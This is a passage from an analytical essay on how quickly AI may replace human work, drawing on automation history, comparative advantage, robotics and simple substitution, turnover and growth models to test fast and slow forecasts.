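The evidence on adoption doesn't clearly support this comparison. American businesses with at least 250 employees were much more likely to use AI in October 2026 than businesses in general. Thompson argues that the fixed costs of using AI favour large firms. Subscribing is cheap, but connecting AI to a firm's records, testing it and training staff can cost nearly as much for 1,000 transactions as for a million. If setup costs $50,000 and each transaction then costs 10 cents, a firm with 1,000 transactions pays $50.10 per transaction, while a firm with a million pays 15 cents.

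A firm built around AI from the start avoids some of that cost because it has no old system to connect. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project that started with no human-written code and reached about a million lines in five months, with three engineers directing AI agents. This shows that a tiny team can now build a large program, but the team worked inside one of the world's best-equipped AI companies, and lines of code are a poor measure of what customers will pay for.

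A new firm must still win customers. Suppose firms built around AI take 5% of older firms' remaining business each year, and no older firm changes how it works. The AI firms' share would take about 43 years to rise from 10% to 90%, or about ten years if they took 20% a year. The higher rate is plausible in software, where customers can switch in an afternoon, but less so in banking, where a new firm also needs a licence, capital and the trust of its depositors. There is little systematic evidence so far on how much business AI-first firms have taken from older ones.

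### Cheaper workers, loyal buyers and the law

When tractors displaced horses, the price of a horse fell, which made the remaining horses worth keeping. Automation can make human work cheaper too, by removing the part that took skill. Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of American clerk whose work computers changed over about forty years:

| | What computers took over | Change in wages | Change in employment |
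|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Mainly simple tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | Mainly complex tasks, such as tracking and pricing | −13% | +175% |

When inventory clerks' work came to require less skill, more people could do it, so wages fell and employers hired more clerks. AI could have the same effect on some professional work. But lower wages protect jobs less against AI than they did against tractors, because wages can't fall as far as the price of computing. People need enough to live on, and many countries have minimum wages.

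Some customers will still pay more for a person, unless the price gap grows too large or an imitation fools them.

Technical progress probably weakens laws less than any other cause of persistence. A rule that a doctor must sign a prescription applies however good the software becomes. Autor and Thompson think AI could let nurses do more of the diagnosis now reserved for doctors, and they expect doctors' organisations to try to prevent it.

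Customers can get around some of these rules. Someone can ask a chatbot about a rash without involving a licensed doctor, so visits to doctors could fall even if the law still allows only doctors to diagnose. Governments can also change the rules to save money or to keep up with other countries.

Workers may be able to win protection by organising, as locomotive firemen did. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening* (2024) attributes slow wage growth in recent decades to policy choices that weakened workers' bargaining power, such as letting the minimum wage lose value, rather than to technology. If so, stronger unions could decide much of what employers do with AI. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI can do their work, workers have to bargain before it arrives or rely on the law.

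### Are workers like horses?

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would become less important in production, just as tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming. Horses had survived earlier inventions. Railways even created more work for them, because goods still had to get to and from the station. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark writes that the number of working horses in England peaked in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. Engines then replaced them within a few decades. The argument that technology has always created enough new work could also have been made about horses in 1901.

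Unlike horses, which could do little besides pull and carry, people can learn new occupations. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to Autor and Thompson. Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* recounts that farming's share of American workers fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, and that farm workers and their children found other work. But if AI can learn the new work too, as Robusto argues it might, this difference between people and horses matters much less.

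Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), gave other reasons to doubt the comparison between humans and horses, including that people can own property and vote. A worker with shares in an AI company receives part of its profit, whereas horses got nothing from the tractors that replaced them. People also buy things, so firms as a whole can't prosper if nobody has money to spend.

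These replies give more reason to think that people could avoid poverty than that they will keep their jobs, since a shareholder can live well without working. Autor and Thompson also point out that about 60% of the value rich economies produce goes to labour. If human work lost its scarcity, most people would have nothing to sell, and a small minority might own most of the machines. They propose giving everyone a share of productive assets from birth, and worry that democracy might not survive if most citizens seemed to contribute nothing. Voters could prevent this outcome only if they acted while they still had enough influence.

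### What comparative advantage guarantees

The economist Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people could keep working even if AI were better at everything. They would still have a comparative advantage in the work where they are least far behind AI. If computing power is scarce, it is best used where AI's lead is largest, which leaves the rest of the work to people. Smith accepted that the argument would weaken if AI competed with people for something both need, such as energy.

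The argument doesn't guarantee a good wage. Suppose a person completes h units of work in an hour, and AI completes a units with an hour of computing that costs r. AI then does the work for r/a per unit, so an employer who could use either will pay the person no more than

w = r × h/a

for an hour. If a person does half as much bookkeeping as AI in an hour, h/a is 0.5. While drug companies are willing to pay $60 for an hour of computing, a bookkeeping firm has to pay $60 as well, and would hire the person for anything up to $30. If companies build so many computers that an hour costs $6, the person can earn at most $3. The person is no worse at bookkeeping than before and still has a comparative advantage in it.

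Clark argues that horses could always have stayed in work at some wage, but that this wage was too low to pay for their feed. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees some work at some wage, but not a wage that people can live on.

Whether wages fall that far depends on how fast the supply of computing grows compared with demand. If people and firms keep finding valuable new uses for AI, computing could stay expensive for decades. The formula also applies only to work that AI can do by itself. When a job needs both a person and AI, as when an engineer directs several AI agents, cheaper computing can make the person's work more valuable. Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

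### Physical work and robots

A language model can advise a nurse, a plumber or a warehouse worker, but it needs a robot to take over lifting patients, reaching behind walls and packing boxes of every shape.

Robots improved quickly in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. General-purpose language models can now also control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

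A 96% success rate may not be enough to remove the worker, because a robot that handles 500 parts in a shift would still fail about 20 times. One person could perhaps deal with the failures of several robots, so the factory would still need some workers, though fewer. A car factory is also an easy place for a robot because the lighting is good and the parts are known. Plumbing is a harder setting because a plumber works in a different house each day and a mistake can flood it.

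Robots also have the high purchase price that slowed the spread of steam. A company can offer new software to millions of customers overnight, but someone has to build, deliver and maintain every robot. If robots could replace ten million workers one for one, and factories built 100,000 robots a year, replacing all the workers would take a century. If production doubled every year from that starting point, it would take less than seven years. Renting robots by the hour would help small firms that can't afford to buy one, but it wouldn't speed up production.

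People displaced from office jobs may therefore find physical work for a while. But if many of them do, they will compete with the workers already doing it, and wages will tend to fall. Lower wages would give employers less reason to buy robots.

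## How much should persistence change a forecast?

In the simple model below, people still do about a quarter of the work fifteen years from now if persistence is included, compared with almost none if it is left out. Persistence does little in the model to protect entry-level jobs over the next five years. The model estimates the share of work AI has replaced at one date, follows that share over time, and converts a fall in hiring into a fall in employment. Because its inputs are illustrative, the results show how the causes of persistence combine and are not predictions.

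### Step one: how much work has AI replaced?

At any date, the share of work that AI has replaced is

share AI can do × share where it pays × share of users who have switched

Each factor applies only to the work included in the previous one, so the factors multiply. Suppose AI can do 80% of an occupation's work, using it is profitable for half of that work, and 60% of the employers concerned have switched. AI has then replaced 24% of the occupation's work (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6).

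If AI became able to do all the work and nothing else changed, the estimate would rise only to 30%. If AI were worth using wherever it could do the work, the estimate would be 48%. In practice the factors change together, because an AI system that makes fewer mistakes is worth using in more places and gives employers more reason to switch.

Neil Thompson's research group at MIT has studied the first two factors. For the first, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) tested 41 language models on about 12,000 examples of work tasks that are at least partly text-based. People with experience of the work judged 60% of the answers usable without edits, but only 27% better than an average worker's. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.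 At that pace, AI would succeed at 88–97% of the tasks by 2030.

The models' success rate was less than 7 percentage points lower on tasks that took a person ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues therefore expect AI to improve gradually at most tasks, rather than suddenly master one group of tasks after another. Employers could still switch to AI suddenly, as shipowners switched to steam on the grain route to Liverpool when steady progress in engines made it cheaper there.

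The tests gave the models all the information they needed and left out purely physical work, so the projection doesn't mean AI could do 88–97% of all work. Mertens and colleagues call the projection an upper bound because it assumes progress won't slow down. Calling it an upper bound may be too confident, since most recent forecasts of AI capability have been too low.

### Where does automation pay?

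The second factor is much harder to estimate. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) calculates it for 420 tasks that involve recognising things by sight. In the paper's model, an employer chooses how accurate a system to build, and each improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose a factory spends $100,000 a year on inspecting parts. It could spend $20,000 on a system that handles 90% of the inspection and saves $90,000. Extending the system to 99% would cost another $50,000 but save only $9,000 more, so the factory should stop at 90% and keep a person for the rest.

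The results depend heavily on how many firms can share a system. If every firm has to build its own, automation is cost-effective for only 10.8% of these tasks, measured by wages, and most of that is partial automation. If one system can serve the whole economy, the figure is 99.6%. Using these figures in step one, with the other inputs unchanged, gives an estimate of 5% of work replaced in the first case and 48% in the second.

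Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be the lasting outcome, but their figures support this only when firms can't share systems. If one system serves the whole economy, full automation is the cheapest choice for 95.8% of the wages.

Language models are closer to the shared case, except for the work of setting them up in each firm. How much work is profitable to automate therefore depends on how much of this setup every firm must repeat and whether AI can eventually do it. The visual tasks that Li and colleagues studied account for less than 4% of all American pay, so the study's percentages are not estimates for the whole economy.

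### Step two: two curves instead of one

A single substitution curve assumes that all uses switch at the same pace. Suppose instead that 70% of uses have a midpoint at year 5 and a takeover time of 8 years. The other 30% have a midpoint at year 25 and a takeover time of 25 years, perhaps because mistakes are expensive, the law requires a person or the work needs a robot.

| Year | People's share if all uses switch quickly | People's share if 30% switch slowly |
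|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 95% |
| 5 | 50% | 64% |
| 10 | 6% | 32% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 21% |
| 30 | almost 0 | 9% |

By year 15, nearly all the remaining human work is in the slow group. This is hard to predict from early figures. A forecaster who fitted a single Fisher–Pry curve to the combined shares at years 0 and 5 would predict that people will do about 1% of the work in year 15, but the correct figure is 26%.

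It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a slow decline as a permanent niche. Between years 10 and 20, people's share of the work falls by only about one percentage point a year, because the quick uses have already switched and most of the slow ones haven't started. This example has no permanent niche, and by year 40 people do only 2% of the work.

### Which inputs matter most?

The next table changes one input at a time.

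| Change to the example | People's share in year 5 | People's share in year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 26% |
| Quick uses reach their midpoint in year 10, not 5 | 95% | 30% |
| Quick uses have a takeover time of 16 years, not 8 | 64% | 30% |
| Slow uses make up 15% of the total, not 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Slow uses make up 45% of the total | 71% | 39% |
| Slow uses reach their midpoint in year 15, not 25 | 61% | 15% |
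| Slow uses have a takeover time of 15 years, not 25 | 65% | 29% |

A five-year forecast depends most on when the quick uses switch, while a fifteen-year forecast depends most on how large the slow group is and when it switches. Doubling the takeover time of the quick uses changes the fifteen-year forecast little. Much of the argument about AI is about how soon the first large wave of substitution will come, which is of limited help in predicting how much human work will remain in the 2040s.

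The example also leaves out growth in demand. If cheaper services led people to buy twice as much, a 26% share in year 15 would equal 52% of the original hours.

### Step three: from hiring to jobs

When there is less work for people, employers can dismiss staff or hire fewer replacements. Suppose they dismiss nobody. Let x be the yearly rate at which workers leave, and q the level of hiring as a share of what would keep employment steady. If employment starts at 1, employers hire qx workers a year while xE leave, so employment after t years is

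E = q + (1 − q)exp(−xt)

The table shows what happens if hiring falls to a fifth of its old level, so that q = 0.2.

| Yearly leaving rate | Employment after 5 years | Employment after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 85% | 74% |
| 10% | 69% | 49% |
| 30% | 38% | 24% |

A leaving rate of 4% might be right for an occupation that people stay in until they retire. Entry-level jobs turn over much faster, because people are promoted, change employers or go back to study. As many as 40% of American telephone operators once left each year. Entry-level jobs therefore get very little protection from the slow turnover that kept horses on farms after breeding had collapsed.

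The formula probably overstates the speed of decline, because people stay in their jobs longer when new ones are scarce. Young Americans in occupations exposed to AI have already become less likely to leave. If the leaving rate fell from 30% to 20%, employment after five years would be 49% of its old level instead of 38%.

### Testing a fast forecast

Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs is a useful test. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported a timeframe of one to five years. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei repeated the prediction in a January 2026 essay, which would move the latest date to early 2031.

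Halving a group of jobs in five years means a fall of about 13% a year. Few of the declines described earlier were that fast:

| Group | Period | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| American switchboard operators | 2002 to about 2023 | 8% |
| British handloom cotton weavers | 1830–1840 | 7% |
| British handloom cotton weavers | 1840–1850 | 10% |
| British handloom cotton weavers | 1850–1860 | 13% |
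| American horses and mules off farms | 1910–1925 | 14% |

The number of weavers fell as fast as 13% a year only in the last stage of their decline, when about 40,000 remained. The number of young women working as telephone operators fell by at least half after a city's cutover, but cities cut over in different years. A fall of 13% a year across all entry-level office work would be unusual, though not impossible.

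With a leaving rate of 30%, employers could halve these jobs in five years without dismissing anyone if they immediately cut hiring by 64%. So far the cut looks much smaller. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations has fallen 11% since November 2022, which a 17% cut in hiring over the whole period would produce at the same leaving rate. If employers made most of the cut recently, hiring is now down by more than 17%.

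For the forecast to be right, the factors in step one must also be high. Even if AI can do 90% of entry-level office work, replacing half of it would require AI to be worth its cost for about three-quarters of that work and three-quarters of the employers concerned to switch. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that the company saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market. A forecast for 2031 could still prove right, but most of the predicted change would have to happen in the remaining four and a half years.

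### Testing a slow forecast

The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute forecast much slower change. Even if AI progresses rapidly, they expected it to reduce participation by 2050 by the equivalent of only about 6% of the labour force.

Suppose that by 2050 AI can do 95% of today's work and is cost-effective for 80% of that work. If everyone whose work AI replaced left the labour force, only 8% of users could have switched to AI by then. If 1% had switched in 2030, that growth would imply a takeover time of about 41 years. This matches the average in Grübler's collection but is longer than the usual 15 to 30 years.

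If 80% of users had switched instead, AI would have replaced about 61% of today's work. The economists' forecast could still be right, but only if about nine in ten of the people affected had found other work or were still looking for it. The forecast is therefore compatible with either very slow substitution or fast substitution that creates a lot of new work.

Gary Hamel's *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum survey in which employers predicted that 92 million jobs would disappear and 170 million new ones would appear by 2030. A forecaster who looked only at the net gain of 78 million would miss most of the disruption.

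*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, models this movement of workers directly. In the model, displaced workers must spend time searching for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI raises American unemployment by about a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, white-collar employment falls by more than 20% and unemployment reaches nearly 12% (Axios, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

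These are scenarios rather than predictions, and one of the main differences between them is the speed of adoption. Anton Korinek said in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (Horsley, 2026) that AI that "can do amazing things" would have no economic impact if nobody used it.

### Weak links

Work that AI can't yet do may limit how much AI adds to the whole economy, just as slow testing and approval can hold up a software project. Economists call such tasks weak links. The economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

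Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put this idea into a formula. Let s be the share of GDP that comes from a group of tasks. Let σ, the elasticity of substitution, measure how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If AI made the whole group infinitely productive and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

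(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5, infinitely productive software would add only about 2% to GDP. For larger shares of the economy, the gain is very sensitive to σ. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy would add about 19% to GDP at a σ of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, and 50% at 0.5. At 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

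The formula also assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over do not move to the remaining tasks. If all the workers and equipment could move and were equally productive there, the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ), and the gain at a σ of 0.3 would rise from 19% to about 78%. Weak links limit growth much less if displaced workers can help with them. Those workers would also increase competition for the remaining jobs, so the people already doing them might not see their pay rise.

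Jones and Tonetti then model automation spreading over time, including to research. If machines keep improving as fast as they have in the American private sector since 1950, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks.

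In the slower version, economic growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them for good. We could therefore learn very little from growth over the next few decades about whether human work has a permanent niche.

The main weakness is the data on past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed. When they halved ChatGPT's estimates of automation, that minimum fell to 0.1 points.

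Critics also doubt that the weak links will last so long. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much earlier, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data from some tasks help to automate others. Growth can then explode even when every task is essential, and it can do so after a period in which AI has automated a few tasks but people still do most of the work. Slow growth in the early years fits both this model and the slower version of Jones and Tonetti's.

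### What to watch

Researchers can track most of the model's inputs. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* sets out a method for measuring effects on employment, and the company plans to repeat the analysis. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, reports that Anthropic's researchers found people use AI for only a fraction of what it could do. The most useful measures would show whether the gap between use and capability is closing and what happens to workers as it does.

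| What to measure | Sign of fast substitution | Sign of persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI completes without edits | Success rises on work that needs a firm's own records and contacts | Success rises mainly on self-contained tests |
| Full cost of a finished task, including checks and mistakes | Falls below the cost of a person even at small firms | Falls below it only at large firms |
| Share of work that AI does without a person | Passes 10% and keeps growing | Stays low while the number of users grows |
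| Hiring of beginners compared with the number who leave | Stays low for years while the economy grows | Recovers, and people who missed out find jobs later |
| Staff at new firms | New firms need far fewer people for the same sales | New firms hire much as older ones did |
| Work left after the easiest uses have switched | People's share keeps falling | People's share levels off for many years |
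| Pay and waiting times for work AI can't do | Pay falls as displaced workers compete for it | Pay rises and waiting lists grow |

Hiring and the staffing of new firms should give the earliest signs of substitution, though a recession could also reduce hiring. The number of uses that switch slowly will become clear only after most of the quick ones have switched.

Surveys should also ask why people still do a task, since the simulations by Scialla and colleagues showed that we can't infer the reason from market share alone. If employers have not tried AI, a cheaper or better-known product might change their minds quickly. If they have tried it and gone back to people, someone first has to fix whatever made them stop. The Census Bureau could tell these cases apart by asking firms whether they have stopped using AI for any task, and why.
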